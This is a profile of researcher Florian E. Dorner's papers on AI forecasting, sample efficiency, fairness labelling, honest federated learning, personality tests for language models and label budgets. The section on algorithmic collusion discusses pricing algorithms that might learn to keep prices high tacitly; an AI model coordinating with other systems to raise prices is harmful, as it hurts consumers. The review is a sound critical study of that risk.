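# Florian E. Dorner: from ETH Zurich to evaluation research with Moritz Hardt

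## Studies in Berlin and Zurich, and first papers on AI progress (to 2021)

Florian E. Dorner is a machine-learning researcher who studies how people measure AI systems, particularly how far test scores support the conclusions people draw from them. As of March 2026, Moritz Hardt and Fanny Yang were supervising Dorner's doctorate at the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems. Dorner's homepage at that date listed a general interest in the societal impacts of AI, with current work mostly on data quality and benchmarking.

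A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score and rank AI models. A label is the answer or verdict attached to an item of data, such as "spam" for an email or "correct" for a solution to a maths problem. Researchers usually score a model by comparing its outputs with labels they treat as correct, and much of Dorner's later work is about what happens when those labels are scarce or partly wrong. The earliest papers mostly avoid this problem because video games calculate scores without labels.

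Dorner holds two master's degrees, one in mathematics from Freie Universität Berlin and one in science, technology and policy from ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal technical university. Dorner's homepage doesn't give years for the degrees, but the early papers list an affiliation in Berlin in August 2020 and with ETH's Institute of Science, Technology and Policy on two papers from 2021. Dorner was already involved in machine learning in Berlin, as Freie Universität Berlin's page *Florian Dorner* lists Dorner as a student in the research group Mathematics of Machine Learning. After the papers in this section, Dorner worked on fairness and honest reporting with Martin Vechev, a computer scientist at ETH, and then turned to evaluation.

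Dorner's doctorate spans two institutions, with Hardt supervising in Tübingen and Yang in Zurich, according to Hardt's website, *Moritz Hardt*. It is part of the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems, a joint programme of the Max Planck Society and ETH Zurich in which doctoral fellows have a supervisor from each. By November 2024, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page *Florian Dorner* listed Dorner as a PhD student in its department Social Foundations of Computation, without a starting date. The institute is a German public research institute with sites in Tübingen and Stuttgart, and its departments work on subjects from robotics and computer vision to the social side of computing.

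Dorner wrote part of the 2021 paper on sample efficiency, described below, as a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed Oxford research centre that studied the long-term future and large-scale risks to it. Fellows led their own project for six weeks under a more experienced researcher, and the institute's *Summer Research Fellowship* page lists a research article as the expected result. The 2020 round ran remotely from 13 July to 24 August and accepted 27 of about 300 applicants, according to the organising team's *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*. The programme grew out of an earlier fellowship at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Taking part is weak evidence of belonging to that movement, since the organisers mention one fellow who had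 barely encountered its ideas before. Dorner's homepage lists no membership, post or grant in the effective altruism or AI safety communities.

### What forecasters of AI should study

In the earliest of the papers, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues asked experts which questions researchers should work on to predict where AI is going, and which methods they should use. They used the Delphi technique, a survey in rounds in which participants see a summary of everyone's answers before giving their final scores. The team invited 32 people from academia, government, industry and nonprofits, and 15 took part. In the first round, these experts answered four open-ended questions. The team merged the replies into lists of questions and methods, sent them back for comment, and then asked the experts to score each item from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.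 Twelve people completed that last step.

The experts rated the question of how to validate forecasts of AI progress most important, with a mean score of 4.62, followed by how to turn forecasts into something decision makers can use, at 4.54. The order of these two means little, because each mean is based on about eight scores with a standard deviation of over 0.7. The high scores for questions about measurement are more notable. The experts gave 4.26 to the question of which performance metrics are relevant and effective, and 4.2 to the question of how to assess the quality of a benchmark's signal. The latter is a fair description of Dorner's later doctoral research.

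Among methods, combinations of statistics and human judgment scored highest, at 4.52. Plain extrapolation of past trends scored 4.07, and forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to make accurate predictions, scored 2.99.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence was thin. The experts who replied had in effect selected themselves, practitioners seemed to be overrepresented compared with researchers, and many participants left items blank for reasons the team could only guess at. The agenda still seems reasonable as a starting list for newcomers to a very small field, and the team claimed no more for it than that. *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published it in 2021. The team had noted in the preprint that few broad studies of AI forecasting had appeared in that journal.

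The agenda also warns that although extrapolating a trend is easy, it is hard to find a quantity that has enough data and tells decision makers something they need to know. Dorner's next paper, a solo one, proposed a candidate.

### Sample efficiency in deep reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it may receive a reward. The training procedure then adjusts the agent to collect more reward next time. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network. Each round of action and feedback yields one sample of experience.

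In a video game samples are nearly free, because a computer can run thousands of frames a second and nothing breaks when the agent fails. A robot is slow and expensive, and it does break. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, therefore argued that rising scores on games are a poor guide to when reinforcement learning will become useful in the physical world. If researchers buy those scores with ever more simulated play, the progress may stay inside the simulator. The number to watch is how much experience an algorithm needs, and the paper defines it like this:

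sample efficiency = 1 / S

Here S is the number of samples that an algorithm needs in training to reach a fixed score on a given task. If one algorithm reaches the score after 200 million frames and a later one after 50 million, sample efficiency has risen fourfold. Dorner preferred this measure to comparing scores at a fixed number of samples, because nobody knows whether twice the score in a game means twice the skill, while needing half the samples to reach the same score has a clear meaning in any game.

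The paper applies this definition to three sets of tasks. The first is a set of 57 Atari games. Researchers rescale the scores so that random play counts as 0% and a professional games tester with about two hours' practice counts as 100%, then take the median over the games. The other two sets involve simulated bodies that have to move, such as a two-legged "cheetah" that must run forward. In one set the agent receives the exact state of the simulation, such as positions and speeds, while in the other it receives only pixels, which makes learning harder.

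Because reinforcement learning results are difficult to reproduce, Dorner took the data from training curves in published papers, which plot score against samples, rather than running new experiments. For each publication date, Dorner recorded the best sample efficiency reached by then and fitted an exponential curve to these values. Papers that did not beat the record still added a data point at the existing record. This keeps one lucky jump from dominating the fit and makes long periods of stagnation count.

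| Tasks | What the agent receives | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | Pixels | 10 to 18 months |
| Simulated bodies, state-based | Exact state of the simulation | 5 to 24 months |
| Simulated bodies, pixel-based | Pixels | 4 to 9 months |

The ranges reflect different tasks and different target scores. On Atari, for example, the doubling time is 11 months if the target is the score of DQN, the DeepMind system that started this line of research, and 18 months if it is the score of C51, a stronger algorithm from 2017. Much of the improvement came from methods that reuse each sample for several network updates. On the simulated bodies, algorithms that learn a model of their surroundings and train inside it also helped a lot.

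Researchers also used far more samples over the same period. Between 2015 and the time of the study, the most frames that any project used per Atari game rose from 200 million to 90 billion, a 450-fold increase that amounts to doubling roughly every seven months. In playing time, this is an increase from 38.6 days to 47.6 years per game. (The paper gives the first figure as 38.6 hours, which must be a mistake, since 200 million frames at 60 per second take 38.6 days.) Training did not take longer as a result. DQN needed nine and a half days of real time for its 200 million frames, while DeepMind's MuZero processed 20 billion in 12 hours on much more hardware.

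The best median score on Atari doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames, and about every 23 months among results that stuck to 200 million frames. Dorner interpreted this to mean that roughly half of the progress came from more samples and half from better algorithms and more computing per sample. He called the exact slopes fairly uncertain, since each trend line was based on only a handful of record-breaking results.

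The doubling times are less reliable than their neatness suggests, and Dorner acknowledged most of the reasons in the paper. The published curves rarely reached the maximum scores reported for the same algorithms, and the shortfall was second largest for DQN, the earliest system in the comparison. This weakens the baseline and may make later systems look better by comparison. The C51 estimate is based on a record that changed only once in three years. The pixel-based tasks dated only from 2018, so their very short doubling times are based on only a few years of results. Extrapolating the trend on one of these tasks would have an agent learning to walk from a single sample within six and a half years, which Dorner gave as a reason to distrust the extrapolation. The count also leaves out the samples researchers use while developing an algorithm, and it covers only popular simulated tasks, because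 hardly anyone was using the existing benchmarks for real robots.

The most serious difficulty in interpreting the trend is that it may reflect growing attention to sample efficiency as well as better algorithms. Rainbow, an algorithm from 2017, became more than ten times as sample-efficient on a subset of Atari games when later researchers changed its settings, mainly by updating the network more often for each frame of play. The idea was old, but people had since started to care about using few samples. Dorner thought attention to sample efficiency had probably grown over these years. If so, some of the measured progress came from gains that had been available all along, and such gains run out. Dorner suggested rerunning the algorithms with settings tuned for sample efficiency, which would separate the two effects but take a lot of time.

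The same difficulty came up in late 2021 in an online discussion of EfficientZero, a new system that had learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play each and scored on average around 190% of the human testers' level. To many readers this looked like a sudden jump. Dorner wrote that the result was somewhat better than expected for that year but did not seem extremely off-trend, and pointed out that it covered an easier subset of the games. The comment included a plot of each year's best results. Another commenter objected that the plot left out several relevant agents and mixed algorithms designed to use few samples with algorithms that were not, so the order in which they appeared could produce a trend by itself.

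Dorner largely accepted the first point, noting that researchers had not optimised for sample efficiency at the start. The missing agents were left out because many researchers had moved from the full 57 games to a smaller and easier set, and Dorner excluded results that were not comparable. That is a good reason, but the researchers who cared most about sample efficiency were the ones who had moved. A trend line based only on the full set therefore omits their newer results, and adding them would mean combining scores from two different benchmarks.

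### Whether pricing algorithms can learn to collude

The last paper of the period deals with economics and law, but it too raises concerns about simulations. Many firms let software set their prices, and by 2021 a sizeable literature warned that such software might learn to keep prices high without being told to. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reviewed that literature from a computer scientist's perspective and found its claims about what learning algorithms could do overconfident.

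The review defines collusion as a coordinated strategy by which firms in a market raise their joint profits, usually at consumers' expense by charging more than the competitive price. Firms normally have to agree on the strategy, watch whether the others keep to it, and punish those who don't. Collusion is explicit if they communicate about these steps and tacit if they don't. For example, two rival sellers might each decide independently to answer any price cut with a deeper one. Once each understands that the other will do so, neither gains from cutting prices.

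Tacit collusion, in which firms reach high prices separately by anticipating each other's reactions, is generally lawful in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts usually look for evidence that firms communicated. A judge also could not sensibly order a firm to ignore its competitors. High prices that two learning algorithms settled on by themselves would generally be lawful too.

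Punishment might serve as evidence of collusion instead, but Dorner distinguished it from ordinary undercutting, where a firm cuts its price because that is its most profitable reply to a rival. If the firm cuts further and loses money now in order to discipline the rival, it is pursuing a long-term strategy that makes sense only as part of an attempt to collude. The test will miss some cases, since ordinary undercutting can occasionally be enough to sustain a tacit arrangement.

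Studies concluding that algorithms of the time could learn to collude in real markets mostly relied on simulated markets simple enough for simple algorithms to handle. In the review, Dorner objected that such simulations leave out the problems that make machine learning hard in practice, and that those problems may be especially damaging to collusion. He cited several obstacles from research on cooperative AI, some of it from DeepMind, reasoning that collusion is an antisocial form of cooperation. Algorithms have trouble modelling one another, because each one's beliefs must include the other's beliefs about it. They may also lack a shared basis for communication or a way to make commitments, and they have none of the norms and institutions that help people cooperate.

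This argument rests on analogy, not on a market experiment, and could hold only for a limited time. Dorner acknowledged that there is probably no fundamental barrier to machines cooperating, since people do so in many situations, and that companies have commercial reasons to build systems that cooperate well. In the review, Dorner therefore recommended watching for early signs that AI-based collusion is becoming feasible, but judged that in 2021 it was probably too soon to rewrite antitrust law for self-learning algorithms. Dorner was more concerned about hub-and-spoke arrangements, in which competing firms hand their pricing to one central provider. These don't require sophisticated learning, and Dorner thought they might already call for legislation.

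## Fairness and honest reporting: papers with Martin Vechev and others in Zurich (2022 to 2024)

Dorner's next papers concern systems that rely on what people or firms report. Two collect crowdworkers' opinions about fair content moderation, and one deals with firms that have a reason to lie to each other. Martin Vechev and Nikola Konstantinov, then a postdoctoral fellow at the ETH AI Center, co-wrote the 2022 paper on fair text classification and the 2023 paper on honesty among competitors. Elliott Ash of ETH and Naman Goel of the University of Oxford co-wrote the 2022 paper and, without Vechev, a 2024 paper on demographic differences.

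### Teaching a classifier which comments to treat alike

Websites can use text classifiers to flag toxic comments, but these classifiers often react to the mere mention of a group, such as the word "gay". Individual fairness is the principle that similar cases should get similar treatment. Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt (later Dorner's adviser) and colleagues described it in 2012. In comment moderation, it means if two comments differ only in the group they mention, the classifier should flag both or neither.

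Someone still has to decide which comments count as similar. Earlier methods swapped words from fixed lists, which can turn "white house" into "black house" and misses differences that go beyond single words. A swap can also turn a mild complaint into a slur, as when a film described as "so old" becomes "so gay". In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) used language models to generate more varied pairs of comments and asked people which pairs deserve equal treatment.

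The team started from Civil Comments, a public dataset of about two million online comments with human ratings of toxicity. They rewrote comments in three ways to get 100,000 candidate pairs. They made 42,500 pairs by word replacement with a longer list, and another 42,500 by style transfer, in which one model blanks out the words that reveal which group a comment mentions and a second model fills the gaps with words for a different group. They generated the remaining 15,000 with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI.

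Crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then judged samples of such pairs. In one study, nine workers judged each of 720 pairs that swapped male and female, Christian and Muslim, or black and white. Workers answered 83% to 86% of the time that it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other, depending on how the team had generated the pair. Simple word lists did as well here as the language models. A majority of the nine workers gave this answer for at least 94% of the pairs, so the majority vote understates how much individual workers disagreed.

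Asking people about all 100,000 pairs would have cost too much, so the team trained a classifier to predict the answers. In each of six rounds, they picked the 1,000 pairs with the least certain predictions, bought one human judgment for each, and retrained the classifier. This gave them 5,490 labelled pairs. They then bought two more judgments for each of 500 pairs that looked likely to be mislabelled, and in 47% of these the majority disagreed with the original answer. Single judgments were evidently unreliable on hard pairs, a problem that Dorner later treated statistically.

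On 500 test pairs with five judgments each, this classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 66.7% at best. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on pairs that need equal treatment and pairs that don't, so guessing gives 50%. At its best setting, the classifier correctly identified just under half of the pairs that didn't need equal treatment and misclassified 13% of those that did.

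Finally, the team trained toxicity classifiers with an extra penalty that grows as the scores of the two comments in a pair move apart.

| Pairs used in training | Balanced accuracy on toxicity | Test pairs given the same label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 82.1% |
| Word replacement, 50 terms | 87.1% | 92.8% |
| Word replacement, longer list | 87.2% | 95.8% |
| All generated pairs | 85.9% | 96.5% |
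| Generated pairs, filtered using human judgments | 85.9% | 97.4% |

The last column covers only test pairs that a majority of workers thought deserved equal treatment. Word lists alone produced most of the improvement, and the difference between the last two rows is within the margin of error. Dorner and colleagues acknowledged that filtering brought no clear improvement, and suggested that there was little to filter out because people already approved of most pairs. That seems right, since people approved of 79% of the pairs in the test set. When the team added 10,000 bad pairs, each matching a toxic comment with a harmless one, filtering raised balanced accuracy from 71% to 79%, although the 71% is uncertain by 17 points either way. The human judgments were more useful for checking the generated pairs than for improving the final classifier.

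The team also cautioned against using the labels directly in high-stakes moderation. The workers all lived in the United States, and they were neither experts on discrimination law nor the people directly affected. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2023 as a "Top 25%" spotlight, according to Dorner's homepage.

### Why competitors might spoil a shared model

Competing firms may have reason to send false updates in federated learning, where several participants train one model together. Each participant computes an update from its own data and sends only that update to a server, which averages the updates and returns the result. The firms benefit because the shared model learns from more data, but each also benefits if its rivals end up with a worse model. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Konstantinov,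 Georgi Pashaliev and Vechev, 2023) studies what happens when every firm acts on both motives.

The simplest case is estimating an average. Suppose three firms want to know a quantity whose true value is 10, and their own data suggest 9, 10 and 11. If all three report honestly, the server returns the average, 10. If the firm with 10 reports 16 instead, the server returns 12, and its two rivals are off by 2. The lying firm knows that adding 6 to its report raised the average by 2, so it can subtract 2 and recover 10.

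In the paper's model, a firm's reward is the average squared error of its rivals, minus its own squared error multiplied by a weight λ for how much it cares about its own accuracy. The lie raises the middle firm's reward by 4 and has no downside for it. The rivals can protect themselves by relying more on their own data, but as long as they give the shared average any weight, a bigger lie does more damage. Dorner and colleagues proved that this game has no equilibrium in which every firm's lie is finite.

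That result needs lies of unlimited size, which real firms might not risk. In an appendix, the team considered firms that can add only a limited amount of random noise. If three firms all add noise with the same variance as their honest estimates, the formula there gives each of them half the squared error it would have alone, compared with a third if everyone were honest. Firms can therefore still benefit from collaborating when there is a fair amount of cheating.

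The proposed remedy is a charge on reports that stand out:

charge = C × (own report − average report)²

Here C is a constant that the server chooses. Each firm also receives the average of the other firms' charges, so all payments sum to zero. If everyone in the example is honest, the middle firm's charge is zero and it receives C, because each of its rivals is 1 away from the average. If it reports 16, it is 4 away from the new average of 12, so its charge is 16C. Its rivals are now 3 and 1 away, so it receives 5C and pays 11C overall. Compared with honesty, the lie costs it 12C and gains it 4, so the firm does better by being honest if C is greater than 1/3.

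The paper's general condition for N firms is C > 1/((N−1)² − 1), which also gives 1/3 for three firms and 1/80 for ten. Above this threshold, honesty by every firm is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Firms also do better by joining than by working alone if λ exceeds N/(N−1)², which is 3/4 for three firms. The server does not need the true value. The idea comes from peer prediction, a family of methods that reward people based on how their reports compare with other people's.

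The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that firms value money on the same scale as accuracy and that their data come from a common distribution. Dishonest equilibria also exist, although Dorner and colleagues argued that firms would find it hard to coordinate on them. The researchers did not prove the scheme safe against collusion, and a large enough group of firms could reduce its charges by shifting the average together.

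Honest firms can lose money too. In the example, the firms at 9 and 11 each pay C/2 to the middle firm because their data happened to lie further out. Such payments average out to zero if no firm can predict where its data will fall. But a firm that knows its customers are unusual would expect to pay every time and might not join, even though its data could be especially valuable to the model. Dorner and colleagues therefore recommended keeping C low and using the scheme only among firms, not individuals.

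For cases where payments are impractical, they proposed that the server add more noise to the average it returns to a firm the further that firm's report is from the average. The penalty for lying is then a less accurate result instead of a payment.

Training a real model takes many rounds of updates, and for this case the proof covers only problems with a single, bowl-shaped minimum and firms that add random noise at levels they fix in advance. Neural networks don't have such a minimum, so the team ran simulations. They trained one network to recognise handwritten characters, with 3,597 writers as the participants, and another to classify the sentiment of tweets. At each of 10,650 steps, three randomly chosen participants sent updates, and the team varied how much noise one group of participants added.

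Without charges, participants gained by adding noise. With a large enough C, they did best by adding almost none. On handwriting, heavy noise raised the model's test loss by 0.042, while 90% of participants paid less than 0.006 when everyone was honest. On the tweets, the corresponding payment was higher, at 0.034 for the highest C tested. Taking the median of the updates instead of the mean, a standard defence, reduced the harm from a given amount of noise, but participants could do just as much damage by adding more. The simulations did not include participants who adapt their lies as training goes on.

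Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, including Konstantinov, later studied the case where participants have different data. In *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024), they designed a payment rule and proved that it removes the incentive to send modified updates under one standard training procedure. Chakarov had previously found a mistake in the code of an earlier version of the 2023 paper.

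Others worked on similar ideas. In *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (2023), participants pay to collect data, and the server corrupts what it returns to each participant in proportion to how far that participant's report differs from the others. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) extends peer comparison to the training of language models. In its tests, honest participants earned between 0.21 and 0.45, those who reversed their updates lost between 0.37 and 0.46, and no attackers earned more than honest participants.

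### Whose judgment of fairness

The 2022 fairness study settled disagreements by majority vote. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) went back to that study's comment pairs to find out who tends to be outvoted. Emilia Agis Lerner of ETH led the paper, which appeared at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

The team chose 1,500 pairs on which earlier workers had disagreed most. They recruited 1,000 annotators in the United States, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Prolific, a similar platform, and gave each of them 20 pairs. The annotators said whether they thought deleting only one of the comments would be unfair, and how they expected the average American to answer.

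The table shows odds ratios for answering that unequal treatment would *not* be unfair. A value below 1 means that the group considered unequal treatment unfair more often than the comparison group did.

| Group (comparison group) | Own opinion | Expected answer of the average American |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over (under 38) | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independents (Democrats) | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans (Democrats) | 1.10, not significant | 1.13 |
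| High school (bachelor's degree or more) | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| White (non-White) | 0.94, not significant | 0.91 |
| LGBTQ+ (not LGBTQ+) | 0.94, not significant | 1.25 |

These differences are modest. If 44% of graduates accepted unequal treatment, an odds ratio of 0.79 would mean that about 38% of people with a high-school education did. Race and LGBTQ+ identity had a significant effect only on what people expected of the average American, a distinction the paper's abstract omits. Lerner and colleagues also reverse the age effect in their text. Their table shows that older annotators were more inclined to insist on equal treatment. Their regression, as they describe it, does not account for each person giving 20 answers, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

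The same answer may also reflect different views. About 8.5% of annotators wanted equal treatment for every pair they saw, and many of them explained that they opposed moderation altogether. Someone who wanted both comments removed would have given the same answer.

The team then trained classifiers on each group's labels separately. The models learned almost nothing from the contentious pairs alone, so the team added the 2022 data, which limited them to the annotators' expectations about the average American. Classifiers didn't generally predict the group they were trained on better than other groups. They predicted White annotators better than non-White annotators, even when trained on non-White annotators' labels. Overall performance differed significantly with the gender, race and age of the annotators who labeled the training data, but the groups also supplied different amounts of data,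 which could explain part of this.

Lerner and colleagues also combined the group-specific classifiers by vote, giving each one equal weight regardless of how many annotators its group had. Compared with a single classifier trained on everyone's labels, the vote was significantly better for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly worse for none. It helped the smallest combination, which had only five people (non-White Republican women aged 38 or over), but also several of the largest.

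This suggests that some of the gain has little to do with representation. A vote among several models often beats a single model even if all of them are trained on the same people's annotations, and the team did not compare their method with a vote among classifiers trained on everyone's annotations. Even with the vote, accuracy tended to be higher for the combinations with more annotators.

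## Doctoral work with Moritz Hardt: what tests and labels measure (2023 to 2025)

Hardt directs Dorner's department, Social Foundations of Computation, at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (*Social Foundations of Computation News*, 2025). In papers from 2023 to 2025, some with Hardt and others with Tom Sühr of the same institute, Dorner examined whether test scores mean what people think they mean.

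### Personality questionnaires for language models

By 2023, researchers were giving language models personality questionnaires designed for people and treating the scores as facts about the models. These questionnaires usually cover the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?*, Dorner, Sühr and colleagues (2023) checked whether the models' answers follow the patterns that give these scores their meaning in people. They tested the largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 and the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

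One questionnaire had 50 statements, such as "I have excellent ideas", to rate from 1 to 5. Some were reversed, so a person who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". The team flipped the scores of the reversed statements, so a consistent person would have about the same average on both kinds. They called the difference between the two averages agree bias. A program that fully agreed with everything would have an agree bias of 4.

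In a sample of about a million human responses, the average agree bias was close to zero. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, higher than 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. The other two models had a bias of 1.5, which would be very unusual for a person (p < 0.005).

The other experiment used the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire. The team told each model to answer as each of 100 invented people, such as a vegan who practises yoga daily and works in marketing. They then looked for groups of statements whose answers rose and fell together. Human answers form five such groups, one for each trait, but no model's answers did.

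A common check would have missed this. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers about one trait go together, reached 0.94 for Llama 2 and 0.92 for GPT-4 in a longer version of the paper, compared with 0.87 for people. But alpha is only a sign of reliability if a single underlying trait explains the answers well, and it didn't for either the models or people. On a fit index where 0.95 is acceptable, people scored 0.79 and GPT-4 at best 0.78. When the team split each trait into three narrower ones, as the questionnaire's designers had intended, the fit rose to 0.90 for people but fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. The longer version appeared at the EAAMO conference in 2025, according to the references in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026).

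Dorner and Sühr's team concluded only that the tests fail for at least one combination of questionnaire and model. Other researchers have developed a method for testing personality that they consider valid and reliable, and have applied it to 18 models, according to a talk abstract on ELLIS Alicante's *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) page. Earlier work from that project found high reliability for Google's PaLM on a 300-item questionnaire. Dorner and Sühr's team thought that the longer questionnaire might suit models better, or that PaLM might be better at imitating people.

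The first of these explanations now looks weaker. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item questionnaire from the same family. People who agree more with the ordinary statements agree less with the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 depending on the trait. Across models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Meyer and colleagues attributed 81% to 90% of the differences between models to a general lean towards one end of the scale, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. The shares for models are so high partly because the models barely differed in the traits themselves.

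Some models leaned towards disagreeing. Dorner and Sühr's team had suggested that models agree too much because human raters reward agreement during training, but this can't fully explain a bias that goes both ways. The bias was smaller in the ten proprietary models, where it matched the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues compared models with each other, so they did not test whether one model can consistently imitate many different people.

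### The case against human tests

In 2025, Sühr and Dorner generalized this criticism with Olawale Salaudeen of MIT, Augustin Kelava and Samira Samadi in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They compared a personality test for a language model to a heart rate monitor that may display a number when attached to a robot arm, even though the robot has no pulse.

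The argument relies on a simple model of how a test works:

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

A question's loading is how strongly the trait affects its answer. Psychologists estimate loadings from a sample of people and use them to choose questions. A test is measurement invariant if members of different groups with the same level of the trait give the same distribution of answers. Without this property, equal scores need not mean equal levels of the trait, even when both groups are people.

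In an example from Sühr and colleagues, the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a human sample and 0.25 when they gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times. With standardised scores, the squared loading is the share of the variation that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explains 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. This example is weaker than the experiments with invented people because the 100 runs differed only through random word sampling, and GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 of the 60 statements.

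The team also explained why it proves little if a model's average scores look human. Average human scores on the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on the five-point scale, and a model that gives the same answer to every statement will also score near the middle once the reversed items are flipped.

They extended the argument to exams and benchmarks. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on law could therefore raise its average score considerably, but nobody would say this had made it generally more intelligent. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but this could simply reflect how much computing power and data were used to train them.

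As examples of the harm, the team cited lawyers who had submitted invented cases from an AI system, and a chatbot company that argued in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide that its chatbot's output was protected speech. Neither example shows that a test score misled anyone.

Sühr and colleagues took Hardt's counterargument most seriously. He sees benchmarks as a main driver of progress in machine learning. When models learn from the same data, their ranking on one test set usually holds on a newly collected one, even though their exact scores change. The team accepted this as a defence of using benchmarks to rank models, but denied that it supports claims about intelligence or comparisons between models and people.

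The title is stronger than the argument, under which a human test is acceptable once someone has shown that it works for language models. A test can be useful even if it doesn't measure the same trait in humans and models. If a bar exam score predicted how well a model drafts contracts, a law firm would have a reason to consider it. Sühr and colleagues would want evidence of that prediction, which seems right, but requiring evidence is less radical than telling people to stop using human tests.

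They proposed no replacement test and acknowledged that several basic questions must be answered first. It is unclear, for example, whether a model is more like one person or a whole population, since it can answer as many different personas. It is also unclear what a representative sample of models would be, since many of the roughly 4,500 on one public leaderboard derive from a few original models.

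### Why one label per item is usually enough

Ranking models is a more modest goal than measuring a trait, but it still requires labels, which cost money. Benchmark builders often pay several annotators to label each item and keep the majority answer, as Dorner had done in the 2022 fairness study. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that this is usually wasteful if the goal is to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers. With a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of picking the right classifier.

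Suppose one classifier is right on 85% of items and another on 80%, and they disagree on 15%. The comparison depends only on those disagreements. Only the better classifier is right on 10% of all items, and only the worse one is right on 5%. Labels are wrong 20% of the time, and the budget covers 3,000 labels.

With one label per item, the label matches only the better classifier on 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9% of items and only the worse one on 6%. A majority vote of three labels is right 89.6% of the time, which changes these shares to 9.48% and 5.52%, but at three labels per item the budget covers only 1,000 items.

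| | One label on each of 3,000 items | Three labels on each of 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final label | 80% | 89.6% |
| Items won by the better classifier | 270 | 94.8 |
| Items won by the worse classifier | 180 | 55.2 |
| Expected lead | 90 | 39.6 |
| Standard error of the lead | 21.1 | 12.2 |
| Lead in standard errors | 4.3 | 3.3 |

The standard error is how much the lead typically varies by chance. The better classifier fails to score higher about 0.001% of the time with single labels and about 0.06% of the time with majority votes. Even perfect labels on 1,000 items would give a lead of only 4.1 standard errors, which is smaller than the lead from noisy labels on 3,000 items.

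The reason is fairly general. If each label is right with probability q, a majority vote of three labels multiplies the expected lead per item by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Labelling three times as many items instead multiplies the lead, measured in standard errors, by the square root of 3, or about 1.73.

This is not yet a proof, because picking the wrong classifier is a rare event and standard errors describe rare events poorly. Dorner and Hardt used Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the probability of such an event shrinks as the sample grows. A user of the forum MathOverflow had pointed them to the theorem's connection with their problem. Their proof covers only sufficiently large budgets. They conjectured that the result holds for all budgets, and a computer search over more than four billion settings found no exception.

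The theorem assumes that items are independent and that each label is more likely right than wrong. It also assumes that labels are at least as accurate on the items that only the better classifier gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right. This last assumption could fail if the worse classifier had learned from part of the test set, including its labeling mistakes. If labels in the example were right 60% of the time on the better classifier's items and 95% on the worse one's, the worse classifier would lead by 2.5 percentage points on average. More items would make the wrong result more certain, while enough labels per item would correct it.

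Voting helps less if labels are much more accurate on some items than on others. The result also requires that this loss not fall mainly on items that only the worse classifier gets right. Wrong labels on those items favour the better classifier, so the errors left after voting would help to identify it.

Even if these conditions hold, the advice fails when items are expensive. In the example, three labels per item become the better choice once an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label, which could easily happen with medical scans. Single labels also give misleading accuracies. If label errors are independent of the classifiers' errors, the two classifiers in the example would appear 71% and 68% accurate. These figures are fine for ranking the classifiers but not for deciding whether either is good enough to use.

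The theorem doesn't cover tasks with more than two possible answers, or buying a third label only when the first two disagree. In the example, that strategy would give a lead of about 3.7 standard errors, better than always buying three labels but still worse than single labels. The theorem also takes the majority view among all potential annotators as the correct answer, so it doesn't help when groups of annotators disagree. Dorner and Hardt still recommended collecting several labels on a small sample at the start, to find out where the instructions are ambiguous.

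### Models that have practised for the test

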